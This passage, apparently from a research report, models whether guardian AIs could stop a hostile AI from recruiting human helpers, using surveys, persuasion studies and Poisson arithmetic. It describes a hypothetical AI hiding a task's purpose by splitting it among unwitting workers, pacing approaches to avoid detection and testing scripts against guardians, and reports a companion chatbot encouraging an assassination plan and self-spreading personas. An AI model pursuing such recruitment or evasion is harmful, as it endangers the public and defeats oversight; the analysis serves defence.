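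A recruiter on a site like RentAHuman may not need to lie, because workers see only their own instructions. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical in which someone uses an agent to learn a person's daily routine. One worker notes when the person leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third records which car is parked outside a house at night. None of the workers follows anyone, and only the agent and its owner can combine the results. The scenario is a lawyer's, and the study of the 303 postings found no complete example of it. The study did find component tasks, including location photographs, telephone checks and the search for a named person in San Francisco.

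Ignorance also removes a common reason to refuse a job, which is fear of prosecution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a worker's criminal liability probably depends on what the worker knew, so someone who honestly believes a job is harmless may have committed no crime. The threat of prosecution won't make a courier ask more questions unless the law also punishes carelessness, as the paper proposes for well-known risks.

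### Attachment and belief

Some people attached to a chatbot have taken serious actions for it or with its encouragement. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a mental illness and talked at length with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. In December 2021 he told Sarai that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said he intended to kill the Queen, it called this very wise, and it later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, armed with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went there.

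Chail brought the plan to the conversation himself, however, so Sarai did not recruit him. The companion app was built to be agreeable and went along with the plan. The case shows that a chatbot's approval can help move a vulnerable person toward violence he already had in mind. A hostile AI would also have to supply the aim, or find people whose plans suited it.

Adele Lopez's LessWrong post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes something closer to recruitment. She collected cases in which a user's long conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced a persona with a name and a mystical way of talking. Users then published the persona's manifestos, argued for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez calls the personas parasitic because this behaviour helps them spread, whether or not it benefits the user.

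Her cases come from people who posted in public, so they cannot show how common the phenomenon is. It is also hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot was leading. A mystically inclined user may coax a chatbot into playing along, and the resulting text may include a call for followers because stories about awakened machines often include one. A persona can spread this way without any system having planned it. The users also mostly posted text online, which software can do without help. The cases are better evidence that people will put effort into a cause they associate with an AI than that an AI can direct that effort toward a chosen task.

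It is also doubtful that GPT-4o recruited the people who campaigned to keep it. When OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. That result would have suited an AI that wanted to stay in service, but there is no good evidence that GPT-4o set out to organise its users. Customers often campaign for products they like, and the model's warmth toward them may have been enough. A hostile AI could learn from this that being liked is useful, though the users willing to sign petitions for an AI may not include anyone willing to hide a server for it.

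### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result is more telling than one based on opinions alone, since people often say they agree with something and then do nothing about it.

Even so, persuading someone to donate is a different task from recruiting an accomplice. A donation is legal, most people approve of it, and the donor can make it while the conversation is still fresh. An accomplice has to act later, often in public, after having time to think or mention the request to a friend, and may risk prison rather than a little money. Fundraisers can also keep asking after many refusals, because people who decline to give don't call the police.

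A ratio also can't be used to work out how many people would say yes. If one person in ten thousand would help with a crime when a skilled human asked, a recruiter three times as effective would still fail with 9,997 of every ten thousand. But AI could approach all ten thousand cheaply and at the same time, which no human recruiter can do. For an open role, this may matter more than any advantage in persuasiveness.

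### The missing number

No one has measured how susceptible people are to harmful requests from an AI. The closest evidence is the response to those RentAHuman adverts. The one for email accounts had 841 views and 87 applications, a rate of about 10%. The rate across all the postings was between 5% and 9%, depending on which total is right, so this advert's dubious purpose does not seem to have put people off.

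That figure could be misleading. It comes from a single advert, which the same person may have viewed more than once. The viewers were looking for odd jobs, so they were probably more willing than the average adult, and applying is much easier than doing the work. Opening a few email accounts is also very different from carrying a dangerous parcel. The share would surely be far smaller among people picked at random and asked to do something plainly harmful.

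Even a very small share of willing people could be enough. If one in ten thousand people with a RentAHuman profile would take such a job, that would be about 79 people.

In a proper test, researchers would ask a representative sample of people to do a task that looked harmful, or whose harm a careful person could discover, and count how many did it. They would vary the pay, whether the recruiter admitted to being an AI, and how much it disclosed about the task's purpose. Disclosure matters because someone who would never knowingly help with a break-in might agree to photograph the door if they weren't told why. Researchers could not ethically let anyone do real harm, so they would have to stage the task, and people might find a staged task less frightening or more suspicious than a real one. There is even less evidence on coercion, because neither the errand sites nor the donation experiment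 involved threats, and researchers could not ethically blackmail people to see how many gave in.

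## How much of the population would guardians have to cover?

For a job that almost any adult could do, a hostile AI would run short of helpers only if guardians covered nearly everyone and almost never failed. Partial coverage helps much more if only a few hundred people could do the job, or if the AI can make only a limited number of approaches. The simple arithmetic behind these claims uses illustrative inputs, because no one has measured how many people would do something harmful for an AI. It shows how the quantities depend on one another but does not estimate how large the danger is.

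### Counting the expected helpers

Suppose that *N* people are able to do a task and that an attacker approaches each of them once. A share *s* would agree if they had no guardian, which makes *N* × *s* willing people. A share *c* of them have a guardian, and it stops a share *e* of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Guardians therefore remove a share *c* × *e* of the helpers, and the expected number left is

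λ = N × s × (1 − c × e)

If *c* and *e* are both 0.9, guardians stop 81% of the recruitment (*c* × *e* = 0.81) and 19% gets through. Because only the product matters, a guardian that everyone owns and that works half the time leaves a hostile AI with as many helpers as a perfect one that half the population owns.

The expected number is an average, and the plan's success depends on the chance of finding enough helpers. When a great many people each have a small, independent chance of agreeing, the number who agree closely follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *j* helpers is

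P(j) = exp(−λ) × λʲ / j!

where *j*! means 1 × 2 × … × *j*, and 0! is 1. For the chance of at least *k* helpers, add up the chances of having 0, 1 and so on up to *k* − 1, and subtract the total from one. For a single helper, this comes to 1 − exp(−λ).

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives the example of a criminal whose attempts succeed one time in a thousand. A thousand attempts yield one victim on average, but the criminal has a 36.8% chance of finding none. The Poisson formula gives the same figure, exp(−1) ≈ 0.368. With an average of five victims, the chance of finding none falls below 1%.

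### An open role

Suppose *N* is 50 million adults and *s* is one in 10,000. Without guardians, 5,000 people would agree to help. With *c* and *e* both at 0.9, 950 would still agree. Giving everyone a guardian would reduce that to 500, because the guardian still fails one time in ten. In each case the attacker is practically certain to find at least ten helpers. Even if nine in ten recruits failed at the task, 95 of the 950 would complete it.

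An effectiveness of 0.9 is also generous. The experiments by Wachowiak and colleagues and by Poonsiriwong and colleagues imply values of roughly 0.5 and 0.25. Even full coverage would leave about 2,500 helpers at the first value and 3,750 at the second.

For the expected number to fall below one, *c* × *e* has to exceed 1 − 1/(*N* × *s*), which here is 99.98%. Coverage and effectiveness would each have to exceed that figure, because neither can be more than 100%. Even if guardians never failed, fewer than 10,000 of the 50 million adults could be without one. An average of one helper would still give the attacker a 63% chance of success. To bring that chance down to 5%, *c* × *e* would have to reach about 99.999%, so only about 500 people could be unprotected, even if guardians never failed.

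Almost all the benefit therefore comes when *c* × *e* is close to 100%. Raising it from zero to 81% makes no measurable difference to the attacker's chance of finding a helper, while raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts that chance from 99% to 39%.

The result changes if the plan needs many helpers. An attacker that needs 1,000 is practically certain to get them when an average of 5,000 people would agree, but has only about a 5% chance when the average is 950. The drop is this steep only because the model assumes an exact value for *s*. If *s* were 10% higher, the average would be above 1,000.

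### A scarce role

Now suppose that only 200 people have access to a certain kind of laboratory store, and that 1% of them would help. This *s* is a hundred times higher because an attacker could study each person and tailor its approach. Without guardians, the attacker can expect two helpers and has an 86% chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to 32% if *c* × *e* is 0.81, and to 2% if it is 0.99. If the plan needs two of these people, a *c* × *e* of 0.81 reduces the chance of finding enough helpers from 59% to about 6%.

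In this example, *c* is the coverage among those 200 people. Reaching 0.99 would be hard even in so small a group, because at most two people could go without a guardian, and then only if the guardians of the other 198 never failed.

### When approaches are limited

Suppose the attacker in the open-role example can make only 10,000 approaches, to people it picks at random, instead of 50 million. Without guardians, it can expect to find one helper, and its chance of finding at least one is 63%. With guardians, that chance falls to 17% when *c* × *e* is 0.81. To get back to 63%, the attacker would need about 53,000 approaches, roughly five times as many.

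| Example | Expected helpers without guardians | At c × e = 0.81 | At c × e = 0.99 | Chance of at least one, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open role, 50 million approaches | 5,000 | 950 | 50 | Near certain throughout |
| Scarce role, 200 approaches | 2 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 86%, 32%, 2% |
| Open role, 10,000 random approaches | 1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 63%, 17%, 1% |

The value of partial coverage in an open role therefore depends on whether something limits the number of approaches. For ordinary criminals, the limit is money. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) disputes the traditional rule that a defender must block every possible attack, since most internet users ignore most precautions and still escape regular harm. Herley argues that they escape because a criminal's average gain has to exceed the cost of an attempt, including the cost of finding suitable victims. Criminals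 are also few, and with two billion users online, even two million attackers would be outnumbered a thousand to one.

Herley also says this reasoning fails if attempts cost nothing or the prize is unlimited, because the attacker then has no reason to hold back and the strict rule applies again. A hostile AI could come close to both conditions. Herley classes scams that require long personal conversations as attacks that do not scale, because twice as many targets mean twice as much work. An AI that held the conversations itself could do that work much more cheaply. If its whole plan depended on a single courier, it might also value that courier far more than any fraudster values a victim.

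The AI would still need accounts, computing power and perhaps money for wages, and Herley points out that an attack reaching millions of people is hard to hide. He leaves attackers with non-financial aims for further research. His argument shows what would have to be true for partial coverage to fail, but not whether it would be true of a hostile AI.

Guardians might achieve more than the 81% suggests against recruiters who have to limit their costs. In Herley's 2012 model, the criminal scores people by how promising they look and approaches only those worth the expense. In one worked case, reducing the share of viable targets from 10% to 1% cuts the number of victims 24-fold, because the criminal can no longer afford to approach the less promising people. In a more extreme case, a tenfold fall in viable targets cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold. The multiples depend on how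 well the criminal can tell viable targets from the rest.

Good targeting also helps the attacker. If its 10,000 approaches went to people ten times as likely to agree as the average adult, it could expect ten helpers with no guardians in place and 1.9 with *c* × *e* at 0.81. Even the lower figure still gives it an 85% chance of finding at least one helper, compared with 63% for random approaches and no guardians. An attacker that could also see who had no guardian could approach only those people.

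Choosing people this well could be difficult when few would agree. Herley calculates that a criminal who needs one success in 20 attempts, when one person in 10,000 is viable, must find traits that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among others. Learning these traits requires many past victims, whom the criminal cannot find without already knowing the traits. But the tenfold improvement in the example is much easier, and an AI might achieve it using what people post about their debts or politics.

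### Why fraud responds differently

If the same guardians stopped 81% of frauds, and each fraud would have taken a similar amount, they would prevent about 81% of the loss. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains why the worst-protected person matters less in fraud than many security experts assume. Someone who attacks a whole population for profit faces everyone's combined precautions, and many tricks that work on one person would lose money if tried on a million. For example, knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that customer's bank account, but finding the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

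Frauds that need helpers usually need a steady supply of them. According to Herley, stealing bank passwords is easy compared with getting the money out. A money mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them, so the number of mules limits how many passwords thieves can use. If guardians stopped 81% of mule recruitment, the thieves' income might fall by a similar share. But a plot that needs only three couriers could still find them among the 950 remaining helpers.

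### Uneven coverage

The estimates so far assume that people who would agree to help are as likely to own a guardian as anyone else. Suppose instead that coverage is 90% overall but only 50% among those people. The expected number of helpers in the open role would then be 5,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or 2,750 instead of 950. In the scarce role, the attacker's chance of finding a helper would rise from 32% to 67%.

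The 5,000 susceptible people are only 0.01% of the population, so such a gap would barely show up in national statistics. In the extreme case, 99.99% of adults could have a perfect guardian while the 5,000 without one were exactly those who would agree. The *c* in the formula is the coverage among people who would agree, which a survey of who owns a guardian would not measure.

Measles vaccination shows how an average can hide this kind of gap. Experts usually put the coverage needed to prevent widespread transmission at about 95%. *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles* explains that outbreaks still occur in countries above that level because the target assumes vaccination is spread evenly, while people who refuse vaccines tend to cluster in certain social groups. *Social Determinants and Outbreak Dynamics of the 2025 Measles Epidemic in Mexico* reports that about 90% of the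 population had been vaccinated, yet 85.5% of the 6,892 people with confirmed measles were unvaccinated. A state's average coverage over the previous decade did not correlate significantly with its number of cases.

The 95% vaccination target for measles doesn't apply to guardians, because measles has to pass from person to person, while a hostile AI can contact everyone directly.

### What weakest-link models add

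Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a city wall to distinguish three kinds of defence. The city's safety may depend on the builders' combined effort, on the lowest point of the wall, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. An open role is close to the case of the lowest point. Only one in 10,000 people would agree to fill it, so most people without a guardian are not gaps, but among millions of them there would almost certainly be someone who agreed.

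In Varian's weakest-link case, no one has a reason to put in more effort than the least motivated person, because the extra effort adds no protection. The level of safety therefore depends on the person who benefits least relative to the burden of the effort. When people differ, larger groups do worse because they are more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome. If everyone is alike, group size makes no difference.

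The person with the least reason to use a guardian might be someone with no savings to protect who finds the warnings unbearable. Someone who expects others to go without a guardian also has little reason to put up with one for the public's sake. The incentives are weaker than in Varian's model because a hostile AI may pay people who help it, whereas nobody in the model gains from a breach.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a single defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if the defender has an advantage at each one, and the defender sometimes gives up without a fight. This agrees with the coverage model's result for open roles. Their result applies less well to the 200 people with laboratory access, because there are few enough fronts for the defender to hold them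 all.

*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment on such contests in which attackers often struck a single target at random. They did so more than 80% of the time when the side that spent more on a target was sure to win it. When spending more only improved the odds, they did so almost 45% of the time, although theory predicted that they would spread their effort evenly. A random choice makes it hard for the defender to know which target to reinforce. The attackers in the experiment had to ration their effort, but an AI that needs little effort to approach each person might be able to try everyone.

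In the "weakest-target" game introduced in *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008), the attacker compromises whoever has the least protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. Players usually spend more on protection than would be best for the group, since each tries to stay slightly ahead of the least protected. In recruitment for a threshold harm, the attacker can also choose the least protected person, but everyone suffers, as when a city wall is breached. Because being chosen does the helper little extra harm, people have no reason to compete for better protection.

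*Blue versus Red* (Fultz and Grossklags, 2009) models an attacker who chooses how many targets to attack and has a chance *p* of being caught each time, so the chance of being caught at least once in *k* attacks is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When one weak point exposes the whole network, the attacker attacks either everyone or no one, because each extra target brings the same gain while the expected fine levels off.

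A recruiter that needs only one helper has a different incentive, because it gains nothing more once someone agrees, while every approach adds to the risk of exposure. If each approach had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the plot, 10,000 approaches would expose it 63% of the time. A cautious hostile AI would therefore contact people a few at a time and stop as soon as someone agreed. Its behavior would be much closer to the example with 10,000 approaches, where guardians make a real difference, than to the one with 50 million.

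### Testing the assumptions

The results are most sensitive to *s*, which is also the least certain input. If only one in ten million of 50 million adults would do a certain task, the attacker can expect five helpers without guardians and slightly fewer than one at a *c* × *e* of 0.81. If only one in 100 million would do it, guardians would cut the attacker's chance of finding anyone from 39% to 9%. A job that anyone could do but almost no one would do is therefore as hard to fill as one that requires a rare key. Widespread guardians might help a good deal against requests for openly murderous acts but hardly at all against requests to forward a parcel. An attacker can often turn the first kind of request into the second by hiding the purpose or splitting up the job.

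People's decisions may also be linked. Suppose the 200 people with laboratory access work for one employer. In nine years out of ten they are content and none would help an attacker, but in the tenth, after a round of layoffs, one in ten would. The average *s* is still 1%, yet the chance of finding a helper in a randomly chosen year is only about 10%, against 86% in the original example. But a patient attacker could wait for the bad year, when there would be 20 willing people and guardians with a *c* × *e* of 0.81 would still leave a 98% chance of recruiting at least one.

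The formula also assumes that the attacker approaches each person only once. Vaccine researchers face the same issue. Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025), in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics*, compare two meanings of 90% efficacy. An "all-or-nothing" vaccine protects 90% of recipients completely and the rest not at all, while a "leaky" one cuts every recipient's risk by 90% at each exposure. Both multiply the initial spread by one minus coverage times efficacy, the same factor as in the guardian model. Over a whole epidemic, though, the leaky vaccine never does better and often does worse. In one simulation with half the population vaccinated at 60% efficacy, 50% of people caught the disease with the all-or-nothing vaccine and 63% with the leaky one.

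A leaky guardian would have the same weakness. If it stops nine attempts in ten, and each attempt is independent, it stops ten in a row only 35% of the time. Ten approaches to each person would raise the expected number of helpers in the open role from 950 to about 3,400, assuming that susceptible people agree whenever an attempt gets through. *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) makes the equivalent point about vaccines. The guardian would therefore give the least protection to the people a recruiter approached most often. Its developers could counter this by having it remember earlier attempts and become more suspicious when the same stranger tries again.

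Guardians may also fail together, especially if millions of people use the same product. Suppose that everyone has a guardian, and that one recruitment script in ten gets past every copy while the other nine get past none. The average is still 500 helpers, but the attacker has a 90% chance of finding nobody and a 10% chance of finding 5,000. For a single attempt, this is much better for the defenders than independent failures, where the attacker would almost certainly find at least one helper. But an attacker that tried ten different scripts would have a 65% chance that at least one worked, and it could also buy the guardian and test scripts in private until it found one that did. With 90% coverage, the attacker would not need to get past the guardian at all, because the five million people without one would supply about 500 helpers.

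Finally, the model leaves out how defenders would react. Websites could close the recruiter's accounts, the police could issue warnings, and guardians could report what they had seen. An AI that contacted 50 million people in an afternoon might recruit a helper before anyone reacted, though it would be easy to notice. One that contacted 300 people a day would take about a month to make 10,000 approaches, which would give defenders time to respond.

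How long defenders keep responding may depend on their costs. In Varian's model, a defender and an attacker each choose how much effort to make, and the outcome depends on which side has the lower cost relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender's relative cost is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender need only do enough to keep it away. If the attacker's is lower, it keeps attacking even when the defender makes the greatest possible effort. Cheaper AI conversations make the second outcome more likely in recruitment unless defenders' costs also fall.

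## Who would be left without a guardian?

No population uses guardian AIs yet, so this section has to infer who would go without one from who uses AI assistants and other digital tools today. The inference is loose because using a chatbot doesn't give someone a guardian, and a person who has never used one might get a guardian with their next phone. But people who avoid AI assistants, can't run them or have nobody to set them up would probably be among the last to get a guardian. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 describe these people fairly well in the United States and Britain.

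### Who uses AI assistants now

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% said they ever use a chatbot, but only 24% use one every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). British figures are similar. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed about 30,700 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 59% had used generative AI, including image generators and some workplace systems, in the previous three months. Among the users who answered online, 35% used AI at least daily, which works out at about 21% of all adults. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reports in its research summary *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 54% of British adults use AI tools.

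A guardian has to run all the time, so daily use is probably the better guide to who would keep one on. Suppose coverage matched daily chatbot use in America and the guardian stopped half of the attempts. In the earlier example of an open role and 50 million adults, the number of willing people would fall only from 5,000 to 4,400. It would fall to 3,775 if everyone who ever uses a chatbot had a guardian.

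Use varies a great deal within each country.

| Measure | Highest share | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|
| US, ever use a chatbot, by age | 66% (18 to 29) | 23% (65 and over) |
| US, ever use a chatbot, by family income | 66% (upper) | 41% (lower) |
| UK, used generative AI in the last three months, by age | 75% or more (under 45) | 8% (85 and over) |
| UK, same measure, by qualification | 75% (degree) | 19% (none) |
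| UK, same measure, by region | 69% (London) | 51% (North East England) |

These categories overlap. For example, British people without qualifications tend to be older, so age explains part of the education gap. Still, roughly two in five American non-users are under 50, since adults under 50 make up slightly more than half of American adults and 37% of them do not use chatbots.

The surveys may also overstate how many people use AI. Only 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit ended up answering, after refusals at every stage. People who are reluctant to deal with strangers or technology might avoid both surveys and AI. Pew weights the answers to match the population on traits such as age, but weighting cannot fully correct for this reluctance.

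Both countries are rich, and 95% of British adults use the internet. Coverage would presumably be lower where fewer people are online or can afford a recent phone. Low coverage abroad matters even to a country with excellent coverage, because a hostile AI can hire people in other countries for any task that can be done remotely, like most of those on RentAHuman.

### Price

*Guardian Angels* sets a price of more than $1,000 a month as its design target for mid-2026, so a guardian would cost over $12,000 a year. For a family of three at the top of Pew's lower-income range, $51,900, $12,000 is 23% of income. Branwen would sell first to people such as chief executives and researchers, and release cheaper versions later.

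Part of the expense comes from the continuous training in his design, which costs about twice as much as producing the text, so he expects the total to be more than three times the cost of running an ordinary chatbot. Running several models side by side to measure how uncertain the guardian is about its user's wishes would add to this. Forethought's simpler guardian would not need continuous training, but Forethought also thinks its running cost might be significant today.

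Prices may fall quickly. Branwen cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year in 2024 and 2025. If that continued and sellers passed on all the savings, a price of $1,000 a month would fall to about $37 after three years and $12 after four.

However, that calculation assumes a fixed level of performance. Branwen expects attackers to keep improving, so a guardian as good as the best of 2026 might give poor protection against a recruiter built in 2030. He also compares the guardian to an Apple phone, which sells for far more than its parts cost because buyers value its security and reliability. The price of adequate protection could therefore fall much more slowly than the price of computing.

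Price may affect how good people's guardians are more often than whether they have one. Free chatbots can already check a suspicious message, and in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, a weaker model gave useful protection against a stronger one. In the coverage model, poorer people might have the same *c* as everyone else but a lower *e*. A survey of who owns a guardian would not show that difference.

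Subscription prices are also unlikely to explain the income gap in chatbot use, since people can use the main chatbots for free. The American survey cannot settle this, because its list of five possible reasons for non-use did not include cost. But people need internet access to use a chatbot, and the cost of that access is a barrier for some people in Britain. According to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have Home Internet Access* (2026), a quarter of adults without home internet give cost as a reason, and 81% of them live in households that market researchers class as C2DE, which broadly means manual workers, the unemployed and people living on a state pension.

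### Phones and languages

A person may want protection but own a device that cannot provide it. Google's scam call warnings, for example, work only on certain recent phones in certain countries. People with older or cheaper phones get no warning during a call, and neither do people using landlines.

Lack of a device is rarely the obstacle in Britain, where DSIT found that 96% of adults have a smartphone, tablet or computer for personal use. But ISPreview reports that a fifth of British adults who go online do so only by smartphone. They depend entirely on what the maker of the phone and its software chooses to offer. Someone who also has a laptop could at least install a browser tool like the prototype that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested.

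Language can leave a gap in protection even on a supported phone. Google's warnings for chat apps work only in English, so a recruiter who writes to a Punjabi speaker in Punjabi would not trigger one. Surveys can also miss people who don't speak English. Asian Americans have the highest chatbot use of any ethnic group in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, at 70%, but that figure represents only English speakers, so it leaves out the people most likely to need another language.

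Language is probably one of the easier gaps to close. General chatbots already converse in many languages, so a developer could add languages to a guardian without rebuilding it, but would need to test whether its warnings were equally reliable in each one. Old phones are a harder problem because they may lack the processing power to run software that listens to calls on the device.

### People with nobody to help

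Many people would need someone to install a guardian and explain it. Age UK (2026), a charity for older people, analysed survey data from 2023 and 2024 and found that only 15% of people over 65 in England use digital technology routinely and without help, including for banking and health care. Another 47% do fewer things online, mostly at home, and about a third of them sometimes get help. A further 25% do even less, usually with help, and 13% never go online. Older people who are disabled, in poor health or short of money are more likely to be in these last two groups. Half of those who never go online say their skills are not good enough.

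Relatives already do some of a guardian's work. Age UK describes Cynthia, a 90-year-old who is completely offline and whose nephew does her banking and shopping on the internet. Branwen's great-aunt had her daughter screen her calls. People like them lack a guardian AI but may be safer than someone who has one and ignores it. But their protection covers only what the relative sees. A nephew who pays the bills online might never hear about a polite caller who wants to have a parcel sent to his aunt's house.

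The group with no such relative seems to be small. DSIT asked people who do not use the internet, or would like to use it more, what holds them back. The most common answer was a lack of skills or knowledge (39%), while 31% said they could ask someone else to do things online for them. Only 8% said they had nobody to help. The people asked make up about 8% of adults, so those who said they had nobody to help are roughly 0.6% of adults.

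Even 0.6% of 50 million adults is about 300,000 people. If they were as likely as anyone else to take on an open task, about 30 of them would agree to it. The true number of isolated people is probably higher, because people who never open their post will not fill in a postal questionnaire. The question also covered only trouble with getting online. Someone who uses the internet easily can still have no one who would notice that he has made a strange new friend. That kind of isolation, which none of these surveys measures, may matter more for recruitment through attachment.

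### People who would refuse

Americans who do not use chatbots are more often unwilling than unable to use them. Gottfried and colleagues report that 60% of non-users give a lack of interest as a major reason and 54% give worries about their personal information. They also report that 45% do not trust chatbots to be accurate, while 29% do not know how to use them. In Britain, 44% of non-users told DSIT that they prefer to do things without AI, a third worried about privacy or security, and about as many felt they did not know enough. DSIT asked this question only in its online form, which left out the roughly one in seven non-users who filled in the paper form and who probably have the weakest skills.

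People would have to trust a guardian more than they trust a chatbot. A chatbot sees what its user types, but a guardian would read private messages, listen to calls and perhaps keep a record of both. In the Pew survey, 71% of adults expect the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Trust may also depend on who supplies the guardian. DSIT found that only 35% of British adults have a great deal or a fair amount of trust in big technology companies to keep personal data safe, compared with 75% for banks and 73% for the National Health Service. Some people who would refuse a guardian from a technology company might accept one from their bank.

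Distrust of AI does not always keep people from using it. American adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group about AI's effect on society, with 48% expecting it to be negative and 14% positive, but they are also the heaviest users. Women are more pessimistic than men but almost as likely to use chatbots (47% against 50%). These people seem to use AI despite their doubts because it is convenient. They would have less reason to adopt a guardian, which mostly interrupts them, than a chatbot that can finish an essay in seconds.

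Forethought expects that many people will not care enough to seek out such tools, and that people could find a guardian too paternalistic. It suggests presenting the guardian as a way to catch silly mistakes and selling it first to organisations where mistakes are expensive, such as finance, law and health care firms. Early coverage might then depend on a person's job and end when they stop work for the day.

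Forethought also writes, about a different tool, that some of the people who would gain most may be among the least likely to adopt it. The tool is an AI coach that helps people reflect on their own thinking. Forethought argues that reflection takes some openness to change, and many of those who need it most have fixed beliefs. The same reasoning applies to a convert who is sure that an AI deserves his help and would never install software to talk him out of it. It applies less well to an office worker who might fall for a fake call from the IT department, because she may have no objection to a guardian but never get round to installing one.

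### People who ignore or disable their guardian

Some people would have a guardian but benefit little from it. Many participants in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues went where the chatbot steered them despite a warning, and they saw the warnings in only one session. A guardian would issue warnings for years, and its false alarms would accumulate.

Suppose a guardian checks 50 messages and calls a day and wrongly objects to 1% of them. It would raise a false alarm about every two days, or about 180 a year. If a hostile AI approaches the owner once a year, at most one warning in about 180 is right, and by then the owner may have learned to dismiss the guardian's warnings. Cutting the error rate to one in 10,000 would leave about two false alarms a year, which most people could tolerate. When real attempts are rarer, a guardian has to be more accurate for its owner to have good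 reason to listen.

Overconfident people may be especially quick to dismiss a guardian's warning as mistaken. When Ofcom showed British internet users a scam email, 82% chose a safe response, such as deleting or ignoring it. ISPreview reports that 14% felt confident about spotting scams but did not choose a safe response.

Young people have higher ownership, but they may also be more likely to ignore warnings. In Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025*, 92% of online adults over 65 responded safely to a similar email, against 83% of all online adults. According to the foreword to Ofcom's *Media Use and Attitudes 2026*, younger people can be overconfident and less able to identify scams in its tests. Older people who go online are not a random sample of their age group, and a mock email is an easier test than a month of friendly messages. Still, high ownership among the young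 could overstate how well protected they are.

Others would switch the guardian off for sensible reasons. A journalist may have promised a source that nobody else will read their messages, and a teenager may not want a parent's software to read hers. Statistics on installed guardians would still show these people as covered.

### Will the gaps close?

AI assistants have spread fast. According to Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 4% to 19%, which is about the share of all adults who used it three years earlier. If use among older people followed the same path, more than 40% of them would use it by 2029. British use of AI tools rose from 31% to 54% in a year, although Ofcom changed its survey method and treats the trend as only indicative.

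Other gaps have already narrowed. In 2024, American men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but the difference has since almost disappeared. Features built into other products also reach people who don't seek them out. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% read them without using a chatbot. If phone makers installed guardians by default, coverage could similarly rise among people with no interest in AI.

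The age gap has been more persistent. The difference in ChatGPT use between American adults under 30 and those over 65 grew from 29 percentage points in 2023 to 48 in 2025, then fell to 42 in 2026. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may explain some of that fall. Ofcom found that people take up AI largely in line with how much they already do online, and it warns that this could entrench existing divides. Reading an AI summary in search results is also easier than accepting a guardian, because it doesn't require people to share their private messages.

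About two thirds of the Americans who do not use chatbots think they are unlikely to start within a year, and 40% say it is not at all likely. That 40% is about a fifth of all adults. People are poor at predicting what they will use, and some of these non-users will surely change their minds once a chatbot appears in something they already own. But if a fifth of the 50 million adults in the earlier example stayed unprotected and everyone else had a perfect guardian, there would still be about 1,000 unprotected people willing to fill an open role.

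The internet is the best precedent for the end of such a process. In 2026, 6% of adults in Britain still had no internet at home, the same share as the year before, despite a government plan to bring more people online. Most of this group (82%) say that nothing would persuade them to get it, but 45% of those same people had asked someone to do an online task for them in the past year.

Age UK does not expect the last few per cent to disappear as people who grew up with computers grow old. People who have used the internet well for most of their lives can lose the ability through physical or mental illness, and sometimes they can no longer afford it. Guardians would lose users for the same reasons. Someone who uses a guardian capably at 60 may be unable to tell a real warning from a fake one at 85.

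Average coverage could therefore rise quickly and still leave several per cent of people without a guardian for decades. If 6% of 50 million adults had no guardian, about 300 of them would be willing to fill an open role, assuming they were as susceptible as everyone else.

| Group | Why a guardian might be missing or fail | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | Weaker digital skills, poor health, little use of AI | Strong on their use of chatbots, indirect on guardians |
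| People on low incomes | Price of a good guardian, older phones, cost of internet access | Moderate on use, speculative on future prices |
| People with few qualifications | Less use of AI | Moderate, because age explains part of the gap |
| People without home internet | Lack of interest, skills or money | Strong for Britain |
| People with unsupported phones or languages | The product does not work for them | Strong on the limits of today's products, weak on the number of people |
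| People in poorer countries | Fewer connections and recent phones | Weak, a guess from figures for two rich countries |
| Isolated people | Nobody to install or explain the guardian | Weak, since surveys probably miss many of them |
| People who distrust AI or monitoring | Refusal | Strong on their stated reasons, weak on what they would do |
| Owners who ignore or disable warnings | False alarms, overconfidence, wish for privacy | Moderate for single sessions, weak for long use |

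## Are the people without guardians the ones most likely to be recruited?

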